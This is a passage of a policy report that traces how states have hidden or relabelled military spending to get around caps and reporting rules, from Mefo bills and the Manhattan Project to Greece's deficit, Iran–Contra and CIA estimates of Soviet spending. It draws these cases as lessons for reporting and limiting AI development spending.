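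The committee was less worried about gifts. The only recent one to Britain's armed forces was £100,000 in 1931 for the Schneider Trophy, a seaplane race, and the air force's published accounts included it. The committee reasoned that a public appeal could not be kept secret and that a company usually reports its gifts to its shareholders, though such a report is less likely to make a gift public if the company has only one shareholder.

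The German delegation asked for a separate table of goods and services supplied without payment, and the committee agreed. Examples included soldiers who brought their own horses, workers whose usual employers paid them while they did defence work, and towns that lodged troops for free. In principle, the cost of all this counted towards the limit. If no account recorded the value, the state had to estimate it and explain the estimate, or at least describe what it had received. The committee made an exception for conscripts' labour, probably the largest unpaid contribution, because it thought this labour would be impractical to value.

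State arms factories raised the same problem that sister companies raise now. A factory could sell shells to the army below cost and make up the loss by overcharging private customers, so the army's declared spending fell while its supply of shells stayed the same. Charging the army the actual cost would prevent this. Subsidies that reached private arms firms through a state-owned bank were harder to deal with. The published accounts would show the state's payment to the bank, but inspectors would have had to read the arms firms' own books to find out how much each had received.

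### Why a total is easier to check than a purpose

The draft treaty would also have set separate limits on army and navy spending on weapons and other war material. The committee concluded that most states' accounts were not suited to this. The same arsenal might repair rifles for every service, and the same warehouse might hold guns and blankets. To isolate spending on war material and divide it among the forces, governments had to estimate between 2 and 99 percent of the amount, depending on the country. Japan could not give even an approximate figure for its air forces, because its army and navy accounts included air force spending. Spending on AI development is hard to isolate for the same reason, since it is spread across accounts organized by ministry and type of cost.

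The committee also warned against using the totals to compare countries. It gave the example of Britain spending £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in each of two successive years, before and after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. Prices inside each country change only a little, but British spending seems to fall by 26.5 percent when converted to francs, and French spending seems to rise by 38.6 percent when converted to pounds.

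Differences in pay also distort comparisons, since volunteers generally cost more than conscripts. The committee thought that comparing one country's spending from year to year was more useful, though even that needs care, because spending may fall when a state finishes building a fortress even though it now has an additional fortress.

### Limiting or publishing

In May 1933 the parent commission discussed these findings and agreed unanimously that a supervised system for publishing defence spending was already possible. Delegations disagreed about whether the first treaty could also limit spending. Eighteen, including France, Poland and Sweden, thought it could. Germany, Italy and four others wanted four or five years of publication first. Japan accepted the principle of a limit but also thought it could not apply yet. The United States favoured publication as the quickest way to find out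 whether a limit was feasible, and Britain reserved its opinion.

Doubters argued mainly that prices were unstable and accounts were late. A limit fixed in marks or francs allows fewer arms as prices rise, and a state can break a limit without much risk if nobody can check its spending for years. Supporters answered that a standing commission could adjust the limits, and that France and Belgium had promised to bring their accounts up to date.

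Worbs, the German member of the Technical Committee, doubted that the published figures would help anyone supervise the limit, because the committee would allow looser checks on figures for publication than on figures subject to a limit. His objection was reasonable, but it also weakened his own delegation's case for a trial period of publication.

Germany left the Disarmament Conference and the League of Nations in October 1933, and the conference petered out the following year. In 1937 the League's Assembly asked member states to consider a convention on publishing military spending without limiting it, but no such convention came into force before the Second World War.

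### How Mefo bills paid for German rearmament

Hjalmar Schacht, the president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, used a company called Mefo to finance rearmament outside the budget. Mefo was short for Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft, or "metallurgical research company", but it did no such research. A few large industrial firms, including Krupp and Siemens, founded it in 1933 with 1 million Reichsmarks in capital.

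Suppose an arms firm delivered guns worth 10 million Reichsmarks. It drew up a bill, a written order for Mefo to pay 10 million on a set date, instead of collecting cash from the army. Mefo accepted the bill, and the government guaranteed it. The firm could then sell the bill to a bank for slightly less than 10 million, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank.

The Mefo bill formally ran for three months, like ordinary trade credit, so the Reichsbank could lawfully buy it even though the law restricted the bank's direct lending to the government. In practice, Mefo could keep extending the bill for up to about five years. The army received its guns and the firm was paid, but the defence budget showed no payment.

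Estimates of German military spending vary, but these are the figures that historians often use, in billions of Reichsmarks:

| Financial year | Military spending in the budget | Mefo bills | Bills as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934–35 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 51 percent |
| 1935–36 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 49 percent |
| 1936–37 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 43 percent |
| 1937–38 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 25 percent |
| Total, before rounding | 18.9 | 12.0 | 39 percent |

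Mefo eventually owed about 12,000 Reichsmarks for every Reichsmark of its capital. A company that set up such an entity today would almost certainly have to consolidate it under the US accounting test that Meta applied to Hyperion, because the company would both make the important decisions and bear the losses.

The League of Nations committee had come close to describing this scheme. In one of its examples, a supplier passes its claim on the state to a bank. In another, a state pays with treasury bonds outside the budget and later redeems them as part of the ordinary public debt. The committee noted that in the second case no payment would appear in the Model Statement at all. It had no information that any state did this.

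To deal with delayed payments in general, the committee added a line for goods delivered but not yet paid for. A state with a four-year limit would have to satisfy this test:

*payments over the four years + unpaid debts at the end − unpaid debts at the start ≤ the four-year limit*

An honest return from Germany would have given 30.9 billion Reichsmarks (18.9 + 12.0 − 0). If Germany had entered nothing as unpaid, the total would have been 18.9 billion.

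The form therefore had a place for Mefo bills, but Germany would have had to report them there. Its officials could have argued that nothing was unpaid, because the suppliers already had their money. Other states would have had a good answer, since the committee's draft clause prohibited using deferred payments "in any form whatsoever" to get around the limit, but they would have needed to know about the bills first. The committee admitted that nobody could usually verify the figures for unpaid goods until the payments appeared in later accounts. For a five-year bill issued in 1934, that would have been 1939. If the government then repaid the bill out of new borrowing and recorded it as public debt, the payment might never appear as military spending.

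The committee did not expect much trouble from delayed payments. Only four of the 27 states whose replies it examined on this point seemed to buy on credit. It also reasoned that credit is expensive and that a state that built up debts would eventually exceed the limit when it paid them. It saw a serious danger only if a state expected the treaty to end.

This was true of Germany, which left the conference six months after the committee finished its report, soon stopped publishing its budget, and was at war by the end of 1939. An AI developer could reason in a similar way. If it expects to make its fortune from one model within two years, it has little reason to worry that its lease payments will exceed a spending limit in the fifth year.

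### From a 10 percent cut to a reporting form

In September 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and spend part of the savings on aid to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal in December, but China voted against it, the United States, Britain and France abstained, and the five did not agree on a cut.

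Under a percentage cut, a state that declares less spending has to cut less. Starting from each country's own budget therefore only seems to avoid the problem of comparing countries. The Soviet Union published a single figure for defence, as it had in the time of the League of Nations, when the French defence ministries' accounts had 804 subdivisions.

In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, disclosed that military spending was 77.3 billion roubles a year. The official figure had been 20.2 billion, largely because it left out the development and purchase of weapons. On those figures, a 10 percent cut in the declared budget would have been about 2 billion roubles, or 2.6 percent of actual spending. The government could also have moved the 2 billion to another heading without reducing military spending at all.

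Western governments wanted common definitions and a way to check the figures before they discussed cuts. For the rest of the 1970s, groups of UN experts worked on problems similar to those the League's committee had faced, such as which activities count as military and how to adjust for inflation and exchange rates. Planned economies added another difficulty because officials set prices, so the price of a tank might have little to do with the cost of building it.

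The experts designed a reporting form, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1980. UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, dates the form to 1981, when the first returns came in. The full version is a grid with types of cost down the side, such as pay, purchases, and research and development, and branches of the armed forces across the top. Governments can also send a simpler version or a single total. The experts kept studying military prices in the 1980s, but states never adopted a common method of converting the figures for use in agreed cuts.

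Most governments do not report their military spending to the UN in any given year. Participation peaked at about 80 governments in the early 2000s and fell below 40 in the late 2010s. According to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), 62 governments, just under a third of the UN's members, had reported by the time officials prepared that year's report in July. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a circular to governments, repeats the General Assembly's latest call for states to report by April 30 each year, but the Assembly cannot punish those that don't.

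### Why the form survived

The form began as a step towards smaller military budgets. According to UNODA, its purpose gradually shifted to transparency and building trust between states. The 2025 report still comes under the agenda item "Reduction of military budgets".

States find it much harder to agree on a limit for military budgets than on a form for reporting them. To set a limit, they have to decide what counts as military spending, how much each state may spend and how to adjust for prices, and they have to trust one another's figures. If one state cheats, those that complied may be weaker as a result. A state that reports voluntarily gives up some secrecy but no weapons, and it can leave a column blank without breaking a promise. If a rival reports a false figure, other states haven't disarmed because of it.

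The low demands also let the states with the most to hide stay away. The Soviet Union, whose proposal had led to the form, did not file a return until 1990. The returns are more useful among states that do take part. When a government reports in the same layout every year, outsiders can more easily notice a sudden drop in spending under one heading and ask where the money went.

Governments would probably accept a duty to publish AI spending more readily than a limit on it, for the same reasons. But the published figures would be least reliable for a state running a secret programme. If negotiators later used the same reporting form to set limits, states that had reported fully would also have a reason to report less.

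### NATO and the incentive to count more

NATO members have the opposite incentive. In 2014 they agreed to aim for defence spending of 2 percent of GDP, and in June 2025 they raised the target to 5 percent by 2035. At least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related spending on infrastructure, civil preparedness and the defence industry, among other things. The targets are political commitments, but they work like spending floors.

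In 2015 Britain began to include items, such as war pensions, that it had previously left out of the defence spending figure it reported to NATO. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded the following year that NATO's guidelines permitted the changes, but that Britain would have missed the 2 percent target without them. The pensions were real spending, but including them raised the reported figure without buying any additional defence.

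Military pensions show how a figure's purpose affects its definition. The League's committee wanted states to publish their spending on ordinary military pensions but leave it out of the limit, because pensions did not add to a country's armaments. NATO counts them towards its spending target.

Governments have more room to decide what counts toward the 1.5 percent for related spending. In 2025 Italian politicians suggested that it could include a planned bridge to Sicily, arguing that troops might need to cross it. The bridge would cost about €13.5 billion over several years, a total equal to roughly 0.6 percent of Italy's annual GDP. The League of Nations committee had generally excluded public works of this kind, even if they would be useful in a war.

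Outsiders cannot easily see how much of this relabelling takes place. NATO publishes each member's total and the shares spent on broad categories such as equipment and personnel, but not the itemised returns behind them. The published figures are less detailed than SIPRI asks for, and they don't show whether a government has counted a bridge as defence spending.

A state subject to both a spending cap and a spending floor would want to report a small figure under the cap and a large one under the floor. Many NATO members already report their military spending to both the alliance and the UN, under different definitions. If governments also reported AI spending in two ways, an investigator with both reports could ask them to explain the difference item by item.

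## How have secret programmes and exempt accounts defeated spending controls?

The United States paid for the first atomic bombs out of ordinary army accounts. Seventy years later, it used a war account that was exempt from a legal cap to cover ordinary defence costs. Greece left more than half of its weapons purchases out of the deficit figures it sent to the European Union because its armed forces kept deliveries secret from the country's statisticians. In the Iran–Contra affair, White House staff used foreign and private money for a war that Congress had refused to fund. Only the war account was public from the start, and nobody discovered the other cases by adding up published budgets.

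### The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion

Under the US Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress appropriates by law. During the Second World War, Congress gave the army huge sums under broad headings, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, drew on two of them. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memorandum that the money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers, the army's construction branch, and from "Expediting Production", a fund he supervised. When the project needed more, he and General George Marshall testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They mentioned the project in general terms and said it was the reason for the large requests under those headings.

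In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, briefed the Speaker of the House and the leaders of both parties there on the Manhattan Project, and four senators received a similar briefing in June. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million for the project that year in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. That was roughly 1 percent of federal defence spending, which was about $79 billion in fiscal 1944. The project had spent approximately $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

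Senator Harry Truman, who ran a committee investigating waste in war contracts, had questions about the project's expenses, but Stimson persuaded him to drop them, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Patterson noted that other members of Congress had heard a good deal from their constituents about the project, which had about 120,000 workers. They knew that the army was building something enormous in Tennessee and Washington state, but not what it was.

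In the end the governments disclosed the project themselves. On August 6, 1945, Truman, by then president, announced the bomb and its cost of $2 billion. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945), issued the same day, described Britain's part. A year later the Atomic Energy Act moved the American programme to a civilian commission. The details stayed secret, but the act also created a standing joint committee of Congress, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

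The army's published total included spending on the atomic bomb throughout the war. A cap on all army spending would have covered the bomb, but a cap on atomic research would have had no effect because the accounts showed no atomic research. Classified AI projects are hidden in the same way inside today's published defence totals.

### Britain's £100 million

On January 8, 1947, a special committee of ministers in Clement Attlee's government decided to build a British atomic bomb and never met again, according to History of Government's *What's the Context* (2022). The money went through the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces. In May 1948 the defence minister said in answer to a question in Parliament that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he did not give the cost.

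Winston Churchill learned the cost of Britain's atomic bomb project when he returned to office in October 1951. That December he corresponded with Sir Edward Bridges, the head of the Treasury, about how the previous government had financed it. The British Academy lists the letters in a collection of documents on British nuclear policy. Churchill then attacked Labour for spending £100 million without telling the House of Commons.

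It was debatable whether Labour had really hidden the money. In Hansard (1952), the official record of debates, a Conservative MP tells Churchill that the Ministry of Supply's estimates for the current year provided exactly £100 million, which any member could easily have found. But that sum covered one year, while Churchill was complaining about several years of spending under Labour, so the two figures probably match by coincidence. An MP who found £100 million in a ministry's estimates also might not have known it was for a bomb.

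The discovery changed little. In 1956 the Conservative minister of supply refused to reveal what the government had spent on nuclear weapons since 1951. When a Labour MP reminded him of Churchill's "ferocious attack", he replied that no government had made a practice of publishing such figures (Hansard, 1956). Four years later Emanuel Shinwell, a former Labour defence minister, complained that the government admitted to spending £1,500 million or £1,600 million on defence when the real figure was £1,800 million. The Treasury minister answered that it was hard to decide what counted as defence, and declined to say more about the Atomic Energy Authority's budget (Hansard, 1960). If Shinwell was right, the published total omitted between a ninth and a sixth of true spending.

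### War funding outside the 2011 caps

A government can avoid a spending cap openly if the law exempts a category of spending. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped US defence spending for each fiscal year from 2012 to 2021, with automatic cuts if Congress exceeded the cap. The Act exempted money that both Congress and the president designated for "overseas contingency operations", which mostly meant the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. No law limited how much they could designate (McGarry and Morgenstern, *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding*, 2019).

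Suppose the cap is $550 billion and the Pentagon wants $560 billion, including $10 billion to repair ships. If Congress designates the repairs as a war cost, the ordinary budget is $550 billion and complies with the law, but the Pentagon still spends $560 billion.

Officials eventually used war funding for routine defence spending openly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Funding for Overseas Contingency Operations and Its Impact on Defense Spending* (2018) separately lists war money that Congress provided expressly for ordinary needs. In 2019 dollars, it was $2 billion in 2015, $8 billion in 2016, $19 billion in 2017 and $18 billion in 2018. Part of the 2017 figure came from a request for an extra $31 billion. The administration wanted $26 billion of that for the ordinary budget and $5 billion for the wars, but Congress granted about half and designated all of it for the wars.

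The Pentagon also relabelled spending whenever the caps changed. In February 2018, a few days after Congress raised them, the Pentagon submitted its next budget and amended it the same day to move $20 billion from the war account to the ordinary one. The following year it moved money the other way, putting $97.9 billion of ordinary costs in the war account in its request for fiscal 2020. It wrote in its budget documents that this was "to comply with" the caps. Only $25.4 billion of the account was for direct war costs. Congress refused the relabelling and raised the cap instead.

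| Fiscal 2020, in billions | Requested in March 2019 | Agreed in August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence budget, up to the cap | $576.2 | $666.5 |
| War account | $164.6 | $71.5 |
| Total | $740.8 | $738.0 |

The two totals differ by less than half a percent, so the cap had affected which account held the money far more than how much there was. The cap was also not a firm limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 Defense Budget Request*, the 2011 law originally set the 2020 cap at $630 billion, and an automatic revision then cut it to about $575 billion. The 2019 agreement raised it well above both figures.

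Estimates of how much ordinary spending went through the war account depend heavily on the definition of "ordinary". The Pentagon classed $68 billion, or 19 percent, of the $358 billion it counted for 2015–2019 as separate from the three wars. The Congressional Budget Office looked for "enduring" costs, which would probably continue if the wars ended, such as maintaining permanent facilities in the Middle East. It put these at $267 billion, or 72 percent, of the $373 billion it counted for the same years.

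The Pentagon was already funding enduring costs through the war account before the caps. These costs averaged about $53 billion a year from 2006 to 2018, and were slightly higher before the caps than after. Their share of the account rose from 30 percent in 2006–2011 to 58 percent in 2012–2018, as the wars shrank and the enduring costs remained. Some of that increase reflects a change in the Pentagon's headings, because support for forces in the region hardly appears as a separate item before 2013. Without that item, the share still rises from 29 to 37 percent.

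Ship repair shows how hard it is to tell war spending from ordinary spending. In 2017 the war account paid for about 40 percent of the work at Navy ship depots, although the wars accounted for only about 30 percent of the ships' use. Nobody could settle such questions afterwards from the Pentagon's payment records, which did not clearly separate war spending from the rest. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2018) was one attempt to establish how much war money the Pentagon had committed to ordinary operations and maintenance.

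Defenders of the exemption called it a safety valve and said the caps would otherwise have forced cuts that neither party wanted. Russell Vought, then acting White House budget director, argued in 2019 that it was the only responsible way to fund defence, because Democrats would agree to a higher defence cap only in return for more social spending. Critics called the account a slush fund. Both descriptions seem fair, given that few in Congress wanted to enforce the caps.

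The war account ended when the spending caps did. In fiscal 2022, the first year without caps, the Department of Defense put war costs in its ordinary request, which it had not done since September 2001. The Senate Appropriations Committee then eliminated the separate category, which had held $68.65 billion the year before. About $16 billion of that was for ordinary needs, according to Federal News Network. An AI spending cap that exempted safety research would also need a limit on the exempt amount.

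### The weapons missing from Greece's deficit

EU members have to keep their government deficits within 3 percent of GDP. Each government calculates and reports its own deficit twice a year, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks whether it has followed the accounting rules. In 2004 Eurostat had no power to audit the accounts behind the reported figures.

The rules counted military equipment towards the deficit when it was delivered. If a government paid earlier, the payment was an advance, which could add to its debt but not to its deficit. For example, if Greece had paid €300 million in 2000 for jets that arrived in 2002, the full amount should have counted towards the 2002 deficit. But the Greek armed forces kept deliveries secret, even from the national statistical service. The statisticians would have recorded the payment as an advance and not known that the jets had arrived,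 so the €300 million would not have appeared in any year's deficit.

Eurostat (2004) describes how Greek statisticians went for years without data on weapons deliveries. In 1996 Greek officials admitted that the armed forces treated important data as secret, and that statisticians were estimating weapons spending from repayments of military debt. Eurostat objected to the method. In October 2002 the officials said that they now received full information on deliveries, project by project, and Eurostat considered the matter closed. Then, in April 2004, the Greek statistical service told Eurostat in a questionnaire reply that deliveries were confidential. By September the authorities had conceded that the statisticians had received no information on deliveries since 1997.

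A new government came to power in March 2004 and ordered an audit of the public finances. It had no delivery dates, so it counted payments instead of deliveries.

| Year | Deficit as reported by March 2004 (percent of GDP) | Revised deficit (percent of GDP) | Weapons spending added (millions) | Weapons spending added (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 | €149 | 0.2 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 | €70 | 0.1 |
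| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 | €974 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | €2,338 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | €1,617 | 1.2 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | €2,409 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | €1,130 | 0.7 |

Over the seven years, Greece paid €15.3 billion for military equipment but recorded only €6.6 billion. The unrecorded €8.7 billion accounts for about two-fifths of the total revision. Most of the rest came from overestimated tax revenue and social security surpluses, and from payments to state companies that Greece had treated as investments.

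In four of the years, 1999 to 2002, Greece exceeded the deficit limit only because of its spending on weapons. If it had corrected everything else but still left weapons out, its deficits would have been between 2.0 and 2.6 percent. The 1999 deficit mattered most, because EU governments relied on it when they admitted Greece to the euro.

The previous government disputed the revision. Papantoniou (2004), in *Change in method of recording Greek military expenditure caused steep rise*, blamed the switch from deliveries to payments. He had a reputation to protect, having been finance minister and then defence minister during most of the period, but he was partly right, because counting payments brings forward the cost of equipment that has not arrived yet. Eurostat replied that both methods should give the same total over several years, and that Greece had probably failed to record some equipment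 that had arrived. Without the delivery dates, no outsider could tell how much of the €8.7 billion Greece had counted early and how much it would never have counted.

Secrecy contributed to the gap, but Greece had also chosen a method that depended on information its statisticians could not get. Statisticians in most EU countries could not obtain delivery data or did not use it, and they counted payments instead. A finance ministry can report what it paid without revealing what it bought or when the goods arrived. A reporting rule for secret AI projects should likewise use a figure that the reporting officials have.

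The European Commission (2004) found weaknesses in Greece's reporting, in Eurostat's work and in the system as a whole. A regulation on the quality of deficit data followed in December 2005, and Eurostat based its visits to member states on it. In March 2006 Eurostat ruled that military equipment built over many years counts toward the deficit when the finished product is physically delivered, according to *Uitgaven aan militair materieel gaan voortaan meetellen voor bepaling begrotingstekort*, a notice on a Dutch parliamentary website. These changes did not fix the Greek figures. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)1* (2010) covers another round of revisions in 2009 and again lists military equipment among the problems. The EU did not give Eurostat wider powers to inspect the underlying accounts until later in 2010.

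### Iran–Contra: money from outside the government

From October 1984 to October 1986, Congress barred US military aid to the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The ban, known as the Boland Amendment, applied to funds available to the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies involved in intelligence. Oliver North, who worked for the National Security Council in the White House, arranged for the contras to get money from other sources.

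Saudi Arabia gave $1 million a month from mid-1984 and doubled that in 1985, for a total of $32 million. At first the money went to a contra leader, who used some of it to buy weapons from Richard Secord, a retired general, and his business partner Albert Hakim. From mid-1985 donations went straight to the two men's network of companies, which became known as the Enterprise. In 1986 the Enterprise also began handling secret sales of US weapons to Iran, and it spent part of the proceeds on the contras. The amounts are from *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of prosecutor Lawrence Walsh's final report.

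| Flow of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received in the Enterprise's Swiss accounts from both operations | $47.6 million |
| Part of this from arms sales to Iran and replacement missiles for Israel in 1986 | $30.3 million |
| Paid back to the US government for the weapons | $12.2 million |
| Spent on weapons and other support for the contras | $17.6 million |
| Left in the accounts when Switzerland froze them | $7.8 million |

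Adding the $32 million from Saudi Arabia to the $47.6 million would count some money twice, because the contras paid part of the Saudi money to the Enterprise for weapons. The Saudi donations never legally belonged to the United States, so they could not have appeared in its budget. But the weapons sold to Iran were government property, and Walsh concluded that the Enterprise had acted only as the government's agent. Beyond the $12.2 million it paid back and about $2.1 million in expenses, the Enterprise illegally kept roughly $16 million of public money.

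Some of the network's defenders argued that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council's staff, or that it covered only money appropriated by Congress. A limit on what an AI laboratory spends from its own budget would similarly miss what donors spend on its behalf. SB 1047 avoided this gap by counting computing regardless of who paid for it.

The Enterprise's books would have misled even an auditor who saw them. In July 1985, Secord and Hakim's Swiss money manager set up a Liberian company called Defex S.A., whose name nearly matched that of Defex, their arms supplier in Portugal. The Enterprise marked up the weapons it sold and sent its profit to the Liberian company, so its records seemed to show the whole price going to the supplier. More than $3 million passed through the Liberian company's account in about a year. The scheme was meant to hide the mark-up from the contras,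 but it would also deceive a regulator who checked payments against a list of known suppliers.

The secrecy misled even other parts of the government. In 1986 the CIA bought a shipload of weapons through intermediaries for $2.1 million, and learned only from a newspaper the following January that the seller was the Enterprise. Congress inquired repeatedly, without success. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation, recounts that Congress had voted $27 million in 1985 for food, medicine and clothing for the contras. Anyone reading the federal budget would have seen that aid and concluded that it was all the contras were getting with the US government's help.

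The network was exposed within weeks. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and captured a crewman, who talked. In November a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran, and later that month the administration announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the contras. Investigators took much longer to establish the sums. Walsh's team had to negotiate with Switzerland and Israel for evidence, according to the Independent Counsel, and the financial records that Hakim gave Congress dated one payment a year too early. Walsh did not finish his report until 1993.

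Congress responded with two laws. In 1989 it gave the CIA an inspector general who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's director. In 1991 it required the president to approve every covert action in writing and to specify whether anyone outside the government would help pay for it.

### How each gap came to light

| Case | Sum | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | The government announced it | About 3 years |
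| British bomb | About £100 million | A new prime minister saw the accounts | Nearly 5 years |
| US war account | About $48 billion openly labelled as ordinary costs, 2015–2018 | It was public; official analysts estimated the wider amount | 7 years from the law to the estimate |
| Greek weapons | €8.7 billion | A new government ordered an audit, after years of questions from Eurostat | About 7 years |
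| Iran–Contra | $47.6 million | A captured crewman and a magazine | Just over 2 years |

The Enterprise's spending was the smallest sum and came to light fastest, probably because so many outsiders were involved. It relied on foreign arms dealers, hired pilots, a Danish shipping agent and Iranian buyers, and the US government could not order any of them to keep quiet. The Manhattan Project spent almost fifty times as much and involved far more people, but it had wartime censorship, and most of its workers did not know what they were making.

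Changes of government revealed two of the gaps, because the new governments could read files that their predecessors had kept closed. Their response depended on whether they wanted the secret spending to continue. Greece's new government could blame the old one for the deficits, so it had a strong reason to publish them. Churchill criticised Labour's secrecy but wanted the bomb, and his own government kept concealing its cost. A government that inherited a secret AI project would probably also conceal its cost if it thought the project was valuable.

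Auditors measured spending best where officials had no need to hide it. The Congressional Budget Office could estimate the ordinary costs in the war account from published budget requests, although it had to decide itself which costs were ordinary. Eurostat knew by 1996 that Greece was withholding military data, but eight years later it still had no figure for the missing spending because it could only ask questions, not inspect the accounts.

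All these delays are long by the standards of AI development. Even the Enterprise operated for about two years before the public heard of it, while DeepSeek's declared training run for V3 took about two months.

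## Can outsiders estimate spending that a state conceals?

Outsiders can usually tell that a state is understating its military spending, but their estimates of the true amount often differ by a factor of two. During the Cold War, the CIA counted and priced Soviet forces, and its total for 1980 was more than five times the official budget. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials published figures in which the 1980 total was about half the CIA's. Much of today's disagreement about China's military spending is over which prices to use, not how much money is hidden.

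### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union published a single defence figure each year, always between 17 and 18 billion roubles. Harrison calls this figure "a transparent lie" in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003), because it implied that one of the world's two largest military forces took less than 3 percent of national output in 1980.

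The CIA ignored the figure and built its own total using what it called the "building-block" method, described in its *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*. Analysts listed the Soviet Union's missiles, ships, aircraft, bases and troops, and estimated how many new weapons it bought each year. They then worked out what American factories would charge to build each Soviet design, mostly with formulas based on the cost of US weapons. Adding everything up gave a total in dollars. To get a total in roubles, they used Soviet prices where they had them. Otherwise they multiplied the dollar costs by a ratio of roubles to dollars, taken from samples of Soviet prices.

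The dollar total was an estimate of what it would cost the United States to have the same forces as the Soviet Union, and the rouble total was used to estimate those forces' burden on the Soviet economy.

Some parts of the estimate were much firmer than others. The analysts' construction estimates drew on about 95 percent of missile sites and airfields, but only 5 to 10 percent of naval facilities and 5 percent or less of ground force facilities. They knew ship prices best, because a Soviet publication explained how to calculate the cost of merchant vessels. They had to extrapolate the prices of guns and ammunition from those of tanks and motor vehicles.

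The method did not work for research and development, which made up about a fifth of the rouble total, because the analysts had nothing to count. Instead, they used published Soviet figures for "science" and tried to separate military spending from civilian. The CIA considered these estimates "of the lowest confidence".

### How a wrong price carries through

Suppose analysts know how many tanks and aircraft a country bought last year, and how many roubles it spent on pay and upkeep. They first assume that equipment worth $1 in the United States costs the country half a rouble, but then learn from a defector's price list that it costs one rouble.

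| Item | Number | US price each | Roubles at 0.5 per dollar | Roubles at 1 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 500 | $1 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| Aircraft | 100 | $10 million | 500 million | 1,000 million |
| Pay and upkeep | – | – | 750 million | 750 million |
| Total | – | – | 1,500 million | 2,250 million |

If the country's output is 15 billion roubles, the estimated military share rises from 10 to 15 percent. The country still has the same tanks and aircraft, which would still cost $1.5 billion in the United States.

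A mistake about one weapon's price affects the total less than a wrong conversion ratio does. If the aircraft would really cost $15 million each, the first total rises from 1,500 to 1,750 million roubles, so a price that was a third too low makes the total a seventh too low. Mistakes in individual prices may also cancel out across hundreds of weapons, whereas a wrong conversion ratio shifts every converted price in the same direction.

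### The 1976 revision

In May 1976 the CIA made a correction much like the one in the example. The figures below are from Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, with rouble amounts in constant 1970 prices.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion roubles |
| Soviet defence spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
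| Growth per year | 3 percent | 4–5 percent |
| Share of national output | Less than 8 percent | 11–13 percent |

*CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker, 1980) calls this a doubling, as most accounts do, although the rouble amounts in the table rose by roughly 40 to 75 percent. About 90 percent of the increase came from better information about Soviet prices and costs rather than from the discovery of larger Soviet forces. The CIA had learned that Soviet industry used far more resources to make each weapon than the agency had assumed, so its dollar estimate hardly changed.

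Those who already thought the CIA was too complacent took the new figure as proof that Moscow was seeking military superiority. Representative Les Aspin drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a country carrying such a burden would struggle to expand its forces much further.

The CIA's critics also doubted its explanation for the revision. According to Harrison, a figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, far above the CIA's estimate at the time, had reached the West through intelligence channels. The CIA maintained that its own work on prices would have led to the revision anyway. If the critics were right, the CIA corrected its estimate because of a leaked figure, after two decades of counting had failed to reveal the error.

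In 1983 the CIA made a second correction, in the opposite direction, announcing that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Until 1982 it had reported that total defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. Noren writes that the news was unwelcome to senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon because President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating.

### What the Soviet Union disclosed in 1989

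In 1989 Gorbachev raised the official figure for Soviet defence spending from about 20 billion roubles to 77.3 billion. Harrison explains that officials had entered weapons and military research under spending on the national economy. Most of the missing money was therefore in the state budget, under a misleading heading.

The new figure was still well below Western ones. A few weeks earlier the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, had estimated 110 to 125 billion roubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. Two former Soviet officials later listed items that the 1989 figure left out, such as investment in arms factories, but these added at most 15 billion roubles. Harrison compares the rival figures for 1980:

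| Source | Billion roubles | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 percent |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9 percent |
| Soviet figure on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9 percent |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1 percent |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 percent |
| DIA, high estimate | 107 | 17.3 percent |

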